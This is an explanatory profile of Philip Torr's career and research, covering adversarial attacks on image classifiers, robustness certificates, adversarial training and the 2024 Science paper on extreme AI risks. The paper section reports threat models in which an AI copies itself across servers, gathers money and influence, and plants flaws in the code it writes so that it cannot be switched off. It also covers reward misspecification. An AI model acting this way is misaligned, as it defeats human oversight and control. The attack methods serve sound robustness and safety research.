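# Philip Torr on extreme AI risks and robust machine learning

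## Who is Philip Torr, and how did his group come to work on AI safety?

Philip Torr is a professor of engineering science at the University of Oxford. He became known for his work in computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph contains, how far away they are and how they move. His research group is still called the Torr Vision Group, but it now describes its work as AI safety (research on preventing harm from AI through accident, misuse or loss of human control) and AI for science. In 2024 he and 24 co-authors published a paper in the journal *Science* that warned of extreme risks from AI.

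Torr took his doctorate at Oxford in 1995 with a thesis on outlier detection and motion segmentation. Software that tracks points from one video frame to the next always matches some of them wrongly, and even a few of these outliers can ruin its estimate of how the camera moved. Motion segmentation sorts the correctly matched points into groups that move together, such as a car and the road behind it. According to his University of Oxford biography, Torr stayed on for three years as a research fellow, then spent six years at Microsoft Research, first in Redmond and later in Cambridge, where he founded the vision side of its Machine Learning and Perception Group. In 1998 he won the Marr Prize, the highest honour in computer vision. He also helped design the algorithms for Boujou, a film effects program that won a technical Emmy.

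He next became a professor at Oxford Brookes University. The Torr Vision Group says it was founded at Brookes in 2005 and moved to the University of Oxford in 2013, when Torr returned there as a full professor. The Royal Academy of Engineering elected him a fellow in 2019, and its citation, in *Professor Philip Torr FREng*, lists only work on computer vision: three-dimensional reconstruction, dividing images into their parts, tracking moving objects, and enabling a robot to map a place while locating itself on the map. The Royal Society elected him a fellow in 2021, also for computer vision.

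### The self-driving firm and the Turing fellowship

The group says its members became interested in whether AI systems were safe and reliable because the group's advances were moving from theory into real-world use. For Torr, self-driving cars were one of the most demanding of those uses.

Five AI, a British company founded in 2016, originally planned to run a fleet of driverless taxis. It co-sponsored a five-year research chair for Torr in the Royal Academy of Engineering's 2018–19 round, and his Oxford title became Five AI/Royal Academy of Engineering Research Chair in Computer Vision and Machine Learning. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy funds leading engineers to tackle industry challenges* calls him "chief scientific advisor to Five AI" and says his research would feed into a shared driverless service, with trials in London from 2020. His Oxford biography gives him the same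 role.

Chief scientific adviser is the best-supported description of Torr's role at Five AI, though other accounts are less specific. Schmidt Sciences' *Philip Torr*, a profile by one of his funders, lists Five AI among companies he took part in "as founder or advisor", without saying which he was at each. *Catz Academics Awarded Prestigious AI Fellowship*, from his Oxford college, St Catherine's, says he founded Oxsight, which makes vision aids for people with impaired sight, but describes him only as "involved with" Five AI. In *Icera team forms machine-learning ADAS startup*, the trade journalist Peter Clarke named Stan Boland and Steve Allpress among Five AI's founders, and the European Patent Office's *John Redford* names Redford as another.

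After its road trial, the firm gave up on the taxis and turned to simulation tools for testing other companies' driving software. Boland, its chief executive, told Martin Friel of *The Independent* that the difficulty was that a developer has to "prove ahead of time that this isn't going to kill people" (*How Five is creating simulation technology for driverless cars*). Bosch, the German car-parts and engineering group, announced in April 2022 that it was buying Five, which then had about 140 staff and a platform that built test scenarios from recordings of real vehicles.

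In 2021 UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research, made Torr one of the first five Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows. According to the University of Oxford's *Turing AI Fellowships*, he received £3,063,356 for a new centre to make deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, "reliable, robust and deployable". In the university's announcement, *Professor Philip Torr named by UKRI as one of five Turing AI*, Torr said he wanted such networks to be "more robust and less vulnerable to adversarial interference". He said this mattered for autonomous vehicles and medical diagnosis, and spoke of protecting systems against malicious agents. Adversarial interference has a precise technical meaning, and is a narrower concern than those in the *Science* paper three years later.

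### How a small change fools a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, computes a score for every category, and outputs the category with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change could make an image network misclassify a picture. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's error. The same altered picture could also fool a second network that they had trained on different data, which suggests that the errors weren't just accidents of one training run.

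Researchers define "slightly" with a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), the largest change the attacker may make. A common rule caps the change to each input value separately. With ε = 0.01, for example, the attacker may raise or lower every pixel value by at most 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels a photograph of a panda correctly but mislabels a second photograph that a person cannot tell apart from the first.

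One might expect a change that small to wash out. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed with simple arithmetic why it need not. Take a model that computes a single score by adding up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, half of the weights are +1 and half are −1, and it answers "panda" when the score is above zero. An attacker can raise the score by adding 0.01 to every input with a weight of +1 and subtracting 0.01 from every input with a weight of −1. Each shift raises the score by 0.01, so together they raise it by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. Reversing every shift lowers the score by 10.

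How much a push of 10 matters depends on the scores the model normally produces. If the inputs are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scores centre on zero with a standard deviation of about 9, so a push of 10 is enough to reverse roughly seven decisions in ten. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing because its shifts aren't coordinated. If a coin toss decides the direction of each 0.01 shift, most of the shifts cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.3.

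In general, the worst-case movement is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. It grows in proportion to n even when the limit on the change to each input stays fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model got 1.6 percent of ordinary test digits wrong, but 99 percent wrong with ε = 0.25, which visibly smudges the digits but leaves them readable to a person. An attacker who has a deep network can do something similar, even though the network is not a simple weighted sum. The attacker calculates whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the error, then changes all the pixels slightly at once. This method made one deep network for handwritten digits misclassify 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average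 confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers.

It is less clear that deep networks fail *because* they behave like weighted sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing exactly how a network's output changes along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version. If Goodfellow and colleagues were right, the output should change at a steady rate along that line, but the rate changed more often there than along random directions. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) offers a partly different account. Averaging the perturbations from many networks revealed shapes that a person could recognise, in one case a frog, so some of the apparent noise may faintly depict the wrong answer. The thousand-input sum is still a sound demonstration that tiny changes can add up, but there is serious evidence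 against it as a full explanation of why deep networks fail.

### Test scores and certificates

The digit classifier was good by the usual measure, answering correctly on 98.4 percent of the test examples, which were held back from training. This score estimates how well the model will do on inputs that resemble the test examples and that nobody has chosen to make it fail. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such models to a Potemkin village, convincing on naturally occurring data but exposed as a fake on other inputs.

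A researcher can attack the model and report how often it resists. This is more informative, but it is still a test score, and it depends on the attacker. A model that resists today's attack may fail against a better one published next month.

A certificate is a proved bound on how the model can behave. In the thousand-input example, suppose the score for a picture is 12. Shifts within the budget of 0.01 can together lower it by at most 10, so the score stays at 2 or above and the answer stays "panda". We know this without trying any attacks. If the score were 7, there would be no certificate, and the attack described above would succeed.

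Deep networks do not allow such an easy calculation, and much of the research consists of finding substitutes for it. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021), a paper with Torr among its seven authors, deals with methods for proving that a classifier's prediction cannot change within a region around an input. Earlier methods of this kind used regions of a fixed shape, so the direction in which the classifier was most fragile limited the region in every other direction. ANCER stretches the region to take in as much volume as it can. The guarantee does not show that the original prediction was correct, and it does not cover changes outside the region.

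Both halves of this matter to a company like Five AI. For the malicious case, *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* gives the familiar hypothetical example of somebody altering a stop sign so that a car reads it as a 45 mph speed limit. The non-malicious case probably matters more to an engineer. Boland required proof in advance, and a car that has driven many miles without incident has been tested only on the roads and in the weather it happened to meet. A certificate covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody thought to try. But small independent shifts to each pixel don't describe fog, a low sun or a cyclist behind a van well, so a certificate against such shifts would be only part of the proof Boland wanted, and perhaps not the largest part.

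### What the group works on now

The Torr Vision Group divides its safety work into two parts. The first concerns generative models, including language models and models that handle both images and text. The group wants to prevent them from producing harmful content or being hijacked by outsiders, and it hopes to extend certification to their outputs. It is also working with the BBC on tools that detect deepfakes and factual errors in news and explain how they reached their results. The second part concerns AI agents, which use such models to plan and then act through software, for example by operating a computer or a website. An agent that fails may take a wrong action rather than just give a wrong label, as an image classifier would.

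The group is also trying to build what it calls "AI Scientists", which would form hypotheses, design and run experiments, analyse the results and revise their theories "with minimal human supervision". The work covers drugs, materials such as catalysts and batteries, and the social sciences, and the group says its prototypes have already found new algorithms and mathematical conjectures. It also wants to extend the idea of a proved bound from image classification to drug discovery, where certified constraints would keep out toxic compounds.

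Torr's latest large award belongs to this second line of work. In November 2025 Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave him a senior fellowship in its AI2050 programme for AI Historian, which he called his "dream project". The project aims to produce a system that weighs historical evidence and tests rival explanations of, for example, why some societies endure and others collapse. The University of Oxford's *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* lists computer vision last among his interests, after AI for science, AI safety and agentic systems.

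The first release does something more modest than explain the collapse of a society. *Chronos* (2026) introduces an assistant that historians can direct in ordinary language, and its first extension extracts chosen information from scanned documents. The developers tested it on three collections of sources spanning three centuries and report high accuracy. It should save historians a lot of work.

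Torr's commercial ties have moved in the same direction. Besides Five AI and Oxsight, he is listed by Schmidt Sciences as "founder or advisor" of Onfido, DreamTech, Visionary Machines, Orphic, Eigent and CamelAI, and its profile says he has worked closely with Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and Sony. In 2024 he became an adviser to CAMEL-AI, an open-source community that builds systems of cooperating language-model agents. His group studies the safety of this kind of system, so the role gives him both practical knowledge of it and an interest in its success.

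The research is joint work, so a paper does not necessarily express Torr's own views. St Catherine's College describes him as leading a large group of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and the group lists 448 publications and more than 121 former members. Students and postdocs often lead the papers. ANCER has a typical author list, with Francisco Eiras of Oxford and Motasem Alfarra of KAUST, a Saudi university, first and Torr fourth of seven.

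Torr is also listed as a faculty member of the Future of Life Institute's AI Existential Safety Community. The institute, a nonprofit that opposes the development of AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity, set up the community for researchers who want AI to remain safe and beneficial even if it surpasses people at essentially every task. Professors apply to join, and the institute invites applications from those who want funding for students or postdocs in the area. Membership therefore shows that Torr takes the subject seriously enough to publicly associate himself with it, but not how likely he thinks a catastrophe is or what he would have governments do.

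## What does Torr say about AI risk, and what did the Science paper propose?

Torr has made few public statements of his own about AI risk. The clearest are two comments in *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the University of Oxford's press release for the *Science* paper of 20 May 2024. In one, he said that the benefits of AI would outweigh the downsides "if we tread carefully", but that one of the biggest immediate risks was that governments and companies would be able to process data rapidly and control society. He feared "some Orwellian future" in which a totalitarian state had complete control. In the other, he said it was time to go "from vague proposals to concrete commitments". Six months earlier, at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, governments had pledged to govern AI responsibly, and they were about to meet again in Seoul.

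In Torr's example, people cause harm with AI that works as they intend. In the same release, some of his co-authors stressed a different danger. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said AI "may escape our control and endanger the survival of our species", and the computer scientist Jeff Clune said a breakthrough towards rapidly self-improving AI could come in any month. Torr signed a paper that treats such risks as serious. His comments don't rule them out, but give no probability or date for them.

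In January 2024 Torr was a guest on the BBC's *Will artificial intelligence erode our rights?*, a radio discussion of AI's effects on privacy, democracy and inequality. These subjects are close to the risk he named in May. His group, the Torr Vision Group, had also responded to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and dates its response to 31 October 2023. Torr is not listed as a witness in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). The committee took a much calmer view of extreme risk than the paper he signed.

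### How the paper argues that people could lose control

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "extreme risks" for large-scale social harms, malicious uses and an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its first two authors, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, are pioneers of deep learning.

The Science paper begins with the speed of AI progress. Investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. If these trends multiply, the effective computing power behind the largest models grows about tenfold a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). The 2.5 comes from a study of computer vision, so it may not carry over exactly to language models. Torr and his coauthors also saw AI starting to speed up its own development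 by helping with programming and chip design. They did not predict when AI would overtake people, but wanted governments to take seriously the possibility that it would do so in many critical domains within that decade or the next.

A chatbot that only answers questions can do only limited harm unless a person acts on its answers, but companies were building autonomous systems that pursue goals and take actions. Developers had quickly adapted GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to browse the web, run chemistry experiments and operate other software.

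Someone could deliberately give such a system a harmful goal, but the authors also describe two ways it could end up with an unwanted goal by accident. The first is that the reward signal, the score that training teaches a system to increase, usually captures only part of what the developer wants. For example, a system rewarded for high customer ratings may learn to pester customers for five stars. The second, which would be familiar to the engineers at Five AI, is that training data never cover every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue the wrong goal in a new one.

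Bengio and colleagues argue that people might not be able to switch off a capable AI system. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have long spread and evaded detection, and an AI system could copy itself across servers in the same way. It could also win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers, and plant security flaws in the code it writes, to exploit later.

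People might also hand over control voluntarily. If AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, a company that pays staff to check every AI decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and armies and governments face similar pressure. Competition alone could cause this, without any AI scheming to take control. I find this route the more persuasive of the two because each step resembles something that organisations already do.

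Finally, the authors argue that safety research lags behind. They put it at an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications, and they doubt that larger models will solve the open problems by themselves. One of those problems is that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one, since the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. Similarly, an image classifier that withstands today's attacks may still fail against new ones.

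### What the authors asked for

In their best-known demand, Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They described this as comparable to spending on AI capabilities, but did not derive the fraction from an estimate of what the work would cost.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" proposed that governments set up expert oversight bodies that could act quickly, with far more funding than almost any plan at the time provided. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million a year, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration, according to the University of Oxford release.

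These bodies would need to know what companies were building. The paper therefore proposes protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reporting, a register of the most advanced systems and monitoring of supercomputer use. Outside auditors would work on the developer's premises from the start of a model's development. They could inspect the model's internal workings and train it further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questioning misses.

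Risk assessment would be mandatory, and the burden of proof would fall on developers. They would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already use safety cases. An AI developer might claim, for example, that its model cannot help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The evidence could include tests of the model, tests of a copy retrained to stop refusing such requests, and the controls on who may use it. If an auditor got working instructions from the model, that would refute the claim. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, have experts check the argument, and hold the developer liable if it later proved false.

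Bengio and colleagues think this requirement is politically workable even among people who disagree about how powerful AI will become. Someone who expects AI to remain weak should expect the requirement to be easy to meet, because it is easier to show that a weak system is safe.

Safety cases are harder to make for powerful systems. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he did not think the kind of safety analysis used in aviation was yet possible for large language models. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the *Science* paper, said AI developers could not show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure was, which the nuclear industry must do. If they are right, an honest developer could not complete a safety case for a very capable model, and requiring one would in practice ban such models until research caught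 up. The *Science* paper comes close to accepting this, saying that "extreme governance measures" would be needed to stop developers cutting corners if ensuring safety remained too difficult.

Other rules would depend on what AI can do. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached set capability milestones, and would relax if progress slowed. For exceptionally capable future systems, such as autonomous ones that could evade human control, governments should be ready to:

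- license their development
- restrict their autonomy in important social roles
- halt development and deployment if worrying abilities appear
- control access to them
- require security strong enough to keep out hackers working for states.

While governments wrote laws, companies would publish "if-then" commitments, each naming a dangerous ability and the safety measures the company would take if it found that ability.

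### What changed before publication in *Science*

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an earlier version of the *Science* paper, came out in October 2023. Its 24 authors included Bengio, Hinton and Torr. Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, joined them for the *Science* version.

The first version already contained the one-third budget, licensing and if-then commitments. The authors later added safety cases, automatic triggers and the 1 to 3 percent figure. They also strengthened some demands. They had first wanted regulators to have access to advanced systems before deployment, but now wanted auditors to have access from the start of development. They also changed a power to "pause" development into a power to "halt" development and deployment. Some forecasts became more cautious. The 2023 kind of claim, that advanced autonomous systems "will pose" unprecedented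 problems of control, was softened in 2024 to say that AI "may soon pose" them.

The description of robustness, Torr's own field, changed slightly. The 2023 text described it as a problem of unfamiliar situations and adversarial inputs. The *Science* version mentions only new situations, and adds that some aspects of robustness fail to improve, or get worse, as models grow. Adversarial attacks still appear in the references, which include a study of strategies that beat superhuman Go programs.

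### Critics of the focus on extreme risk

The Lords committee reported in February 2024, between the two versions. It called concerns about existential risk, meaning a global threat to human life, "exaggerated" and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities. It considered such risks almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. It thought the government had become too narrowly focused on high-stakes safety and was neglecting AI's opportunities and near-term harms such as fraud, disinformation and child abuse imagery.

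The evidence for the ten-year judgement was mixed. Bean, Kirk and colleagues from the Oxford Internet Institute emphasised in *written evidence (LLM0074)* that current abilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat would require. Russell agreed that language models were unable to make and carry out long-term plans, but could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. The committee also cited surveys that estimated a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2035.

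The committee's practical advice was closer to the *Science* paper than you would expect from its use of the word "exaggerated". It treated catastrophic risk separately, using an indicative threshold of more than 1,000 deaths in the UK or over £10 billion in damage. It thought such an event unlikely within three years but could not rule it out. It was also troubled that nobody had agreed on warning signs. It therefore wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, and said it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms.

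Several of Torr's Oxford colleagues had raised similar objections in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (October 2023). Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, called existential fears "misplaced" because AI was several stages of development away from going out of control. He saw a present danger in AI systems that decide who gets access to services such as finance and education, because they can exclude people or perpetuate old biases. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute was relieved that the government had turned from "far-fetched long-term risks" to known, near-term ones.

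Lionel Tarassenko, a professor in Torr's own department, objected to the method. He argued that extrapolation often gives results no better than random, so thinking about long-term risks without data achieves little. He recommended that independent researchers study the dangerous behaviour of robotaxis, and called for regulation if the companies refused to share their records.

Tarassenko is right that long-range forecasts of AI are weak, but that also means they can't show that the danger is distant. Automatic triggers are a sensible response to this uncertainty because a government can write them without first deciding whose forecast to believe. Somebody still has to measure what a model can do, and the authors admit that current tests miss things.

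In both versions, Bengio and colleagues answered the charge of distraction by writing, "This is not a question of either/or." They argued that present and future harms often share mechanisms and solutions, so the same investment helps with both. This is convincing for many of their demands. Incident reports would cover the robotaxis that worry Tarassenko, and an auditor who can examine a model's workings can look for bias as well as for an ability to hack. The argument is less convincing when applied to ministers' limited attention, which was much of the committee's complaint.

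Another difficulty is that Torr named government control of society as a leading risk, yet a government that licenses advanced AI and monitors supercomputers gains power over the technology. The paper mentions pervasive surveillance and the danger of AI in the hands of a few powerful actors. But most of its detailed demands bind developers, and it includes much less about how to limit what a state may do with AI.

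### Where the demands stand in late 2026

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold works as an automatic trigger, but the computing power used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The Act also does not require developers to obtain a licence before building such a model, so it falls well short of what the *Science* paper proposed for exceptionally capable systems.

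Britain has committed £400 million to its AI Safety Institute to the end of the decade, according to *AI large language models have started a global discussion*, the UK Parliament's summary of the Lords report. Spread evenly over seven years, that is about £57 million a year. This is several times the American institute's $10 million, which the Oxford release criticised, but only around 1 percent of the Food and Drug Administration's budget.

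Safety cases still face a problem of evidence, because a law can make developers responsible for proving that a model is safe but can't provide the methods for doing so. In September 2026, Osborne and Barez's *Flying blind into the AI age* described an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

AI companies themselves now warn of existential risk. In *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) respond that the public, which funds and fuels the technology, should demand more from these companies than promises of economic growth.

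### Open models and the case for licensing

Torr also co-authored two papers in favour of open-source generative AI, which came out in April and May 2024, around the same time as the *Science* paper. Francisco Eiras, who had led the ANCER work on certificates, was the first author of both. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* argues for responsible open release in the near and medium term, and warns that tighter regulation, which some large technology companies support, could endanger open development. Its longer companion, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, concludes that the benefits of openness outweigh the risks.

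For the models of 2024, this is compatible with a call for licensing and access controls. Bengio and colleagues reserved licensing for exceptionally capable future systems, and wanted regulators to spare low-risk research and small, predictable models from undue bureaucracy. The shorter open-source paper limits its case to the near and medium term. The two positions could conflict over more capable models, because anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it, so its developer cannot control access after release.

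The companion paper is harder to reconcile with licensing, because it also considers models more capable than those of its time and still favours openness on balance. A supporter of both positions could say that openness is better overall but that the most capable models can be exceptions. Openness may also appeal to anyone who shares Torr's fear of concentrated control, since it prevents a few companies or governments from keeping the technology to themselves. His AI Historian project follows the same principle, and according to Schmidt Sciences, all its software and datasets will be open source.

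The main difficulty is deciding when a model has become too capable to release. Google DeepMind told the Lords committee that people can get round any safeguards on an openly available model, and that the spread of its capabilities is "irreversible". After Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in 2023, users reportedly took two weeks to turn it into chatbots that produced hate speech. The committee still thought a complete ban on open models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective, and noted that thieves or disgruntled employees can leak closed models too.

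Automatic triggers don't solve this problem. If tests miss a dangerous ability that someone discovers a year later, a regulator can order a company to restrict a model on its own servers but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. An open release therefore needs a wider safety margin than a closed one.

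## How does his group attack, train and verify image models?

A safety case needs evidence about how a model behaves when somebody tries to make it fail. Torr's group has spent years developing ways to get this evidence for image models. Its members attack networks to find their weak points, train them to resist attack, and write programs that can prove a network will not fail within stated limits.

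### Attacking networks that label every pixel

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a label, such as road, car, pedestrian or sky. This is more useful to a driverless car than one label for the whole picture, because the label "street" doesn't show where the kerb is. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2018) attacked eight segmentation designs. They used 346 internet photographs from the Pascal VOC collection and 500 road scenes from Cityscapes, taken by cameras mounted on cars.

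They scored each network by how well the areas it marked overlapped with the true ones, then measured what share of that score remained after an attack. The limit on how much an attack could change each pixel value ranged from 0.25 to 32, on a scale of 0 to 255. Changes became visible at about 4. At 0.25, most pixels would round back to their original values, yet every network still lost at least 9 percent of its score.

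PSPNet was the most accurate network on clean images, but Deeplab v2 beat it on altered Pascal VOC images at every level of alteration tested. Larger networks were not reliably more robust. E-Net, whose parameters take up 1.5 megabytes, was often about as robust as Dilated-Net, which needs 512.6. This was encouraging for carmakers, who often have to fit a network onto a small onboard computer. Networks with residual connections, shortcuts that carry a layer's input past that layer, generally did better than those without, though the researchers could not explain why.

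Deeplab v2 owed much of its advantage to processing each image at three sizes, 50, 75 and 100 percent of full resolution, and keeping the most confident answer for each pixel. A perturbation built for one size often fails at another. In one multi-step attack with a budget of 8, the same perturbations cut the half-resolution version of Deeplab to 18 percent of its score and left the full-resolution version's score unchanged. But an attacker who knows about the three sizes can build a perturbation against all of them at once, which cut the complete network to 21.5 percent of its score. In the longer version of the study, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) tested other ways of transforming the input. These also helped a lot against an attacker who didn't know about them, but only marginally against one who did.

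Another network, CRF-RNN, looked safer than it was. It adds a conditional random field, a stage that encourages nearby and similar-looking pixels to share a label, to an older network, FCN8s. CRF-RNN resisted untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, noticeably better than FCN8s did. The researchers found that robustness was associated with confidence. CRF-RNN gave its chosen labels an average probability of 99.1 percent, against 95.2 percent for FCN8s. More smoothing by the conditional random field did not increase robustness, which suggests that CRF-RNN did not resist attacks by smoothing away the attacker's noise.

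Confidence matters because the attacker decides how to change each pixel using the gradient, which measures how small changes to that pixel affect the network's error. The usual error measure is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the label in question. The error is about 0.049 when p is 95.2 percent and 0.009 when p is 99.1 percent. When a network is nearly certain, small pixel changes hardly affect the error, so the gradient gives the attacker little information about how to change the image, an effect researchers call gradient masking.

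Arnab and colleagues got round it in two ways. First, they built perturbations on FCN8s, whose gradient was still informative, and applied them to CRF-RNN. These did more damage than perturbations built on CRF-RNN itself. Second, they pushed the network towards the label it scored as least likely. The error measured against that label is large, so the gradient is strong. Under this attack, CRF-RNN did barely better than FCN8s.

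The rankings of these networks are now mostly of historical interest, but the warning about weak attacks still holds. In *Robust Semantic Segmentation*, Croce, Singh and Hein designed stronger attacks and showed that earlier ones could make a segmentation network look more robust than it was. Torr's later work had the same problem. He co-authored SegPGD, an attack that can also supply training examples. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reported that the SegPGD training recipe, which used equal numbers of altered and clean images, produced networks with no robustness by any measure. Even the best networks in that comparison seemed to protect large objects at the expense of small ones, which is worrying for a car that must detect distant pedestrians.

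### Training a network on attacks

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training process. Written as a formula, the aim is to find

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ its correct label, δᵢ the attacker's change to the image, θ the network's weights and L the error. The inner part searches for the change that makes the error largest without moving any pixel value by more than ε. The outer part adjusts the weights to make the error small on the images changed this way.

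Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently for every network, so researchers approximate it. The standard approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image in small steps. After each step, it recalculates the gradient and pulls back any pixel that has changed by more than the allowed amount. Each step takes one pass through the network and back. Training with ten-step PGD therefore takes 11 passes for each batch of images, ten to alter the images and one to update the weights. Training with FGSM, the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes two.

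But single-step training can fail abruptly. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter described robustness against PGD suddenly dropping to zero, and named this failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. At about the thirteenth pass through the training data, the network's accuracy against a ten-step attack collapsed, while its accuracy against the single-step attack jumped. A developer who monitored only the single-step attack used in training would have seen an improvement.

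The cause seems to be the shape of the error. A single large step finds an image that the network gets wrong only if the error rises roughly steadily along that step. After the collapse, the error peaks sharply close to the original image and then falls, so the step overshoots the peak and lands on an image that the network gets right. A multi-step attack can still find the peak.

Wong and colleagues' remedy was to start the attack from a random point within the budget. This version, RS-FGSM, worked for moderate budgets but collapsed at larger ones. Another remedy, GradAlign, penalises the network when its gradient changes direction too sharply near an image. It prevented the collapse in more cases but tripled the computation needed for training.

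de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a cheaper solution. Torr was the fifth of seven authors, and the acknowledgements credit his Turing fellowship and Five AI. RS-FGSM clips the final picture so that noise and attack together stay within the budget. Strong noise then uses up most of the allowance, and clipping cuts away much of the attack. The new method, N-FGSM, treats the noisy picture as a fresh starting point and doesn't clip. By default it shifts each pixel at random by up to twice the budget, then adds a full attack step. With a budget of 8/255, a training pixel can therefore move by as much as 24/255, although the researchers still tested the finished network at 8/255.

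The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with one mid-sized network architecture. "Robust accuracy" is the share of test images the network labelled correctly under a 50-step attack with ten random restarts. Each network was trained for the same attack budget it was tested on. The cost column gives the number of passes through the network relative to FGSM, which is set to 1.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 16/255 | Relative cost |
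|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1 |
| RS-FGSM | 84.1% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 1 |
| GradAlign | 81.9% | 48.1% | 26.6% | 3 |
| N-FGSM | 80.6% | 48.1% | 27.7% | 1 |
| PGD, ten steps | 80.7% | 51.3% | 32.2% | 5.5 |

N-FGSM matched GradAlign with a third of the computation, but ten-step training remained better, and its lead grew with the budget. To check that N-FGSM's robustness came from the extra noise, de Jorge and colleagues also tried enlarging the attack step without adding noise, and robust accuracy fell to zero. N-FGSM also avoided the collapse on ImageNet, a far larger and more varied set of photographs, but it classified only 17.1 percent of the altered pictures correctly with a budget of 6/255.

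Testing the same networks with AutoAttack, a suite of strong attacks, lowered N-FGSM's robust accuracy from 48.1 to 44.4 percent at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and from 27.7 to 19.0 percent at 16/255.

By October 2024, AutoAttack had become the standard test, according to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024). The same paper found that N-FGSM still outperformed several other single-step remedies for catastrophic overfitting, but also suffered from it at larger budgets. De Jorge and colleagues had already had to adjust the method's settings for some larger budgets, so their claim that it "does not suffer" from the problem was too strong. The 2024 researchers tried to prevent the overfitting with certified training, which uses both attacks and proved bounds on the network's error.

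### Proving that no attack exists

A certificate, unlike a test score, requires a proof. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) introduced a faster way to search for such a proof. Torr was the third of five authors.

Their method first reduces the property to be proved to whether a single number is positive. For example, to prove that a picture's label cannot change, they add layers to the network that output the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. They then need to determine whether the lowest possible output over all allowed inputs is above zero. If it is, the property holds. Any input that gives an output of zero or less is a counterexample.

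Most image networks of the time used ReLUs, units that leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If you know which side of zero each unit's input is on, the network reduces to a weighted sum, and its minimum is easy to find. But each unit has two possible states, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states.

Branch and bound avoids checking most of them. The program quickly calculates a lower bound on the output over the whole set of inputs. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. If not, the program splits the problem into smaller parts, bounds each one and discards those with a positive bound. It also tests individual inputs and stops if it finds a counterexample.

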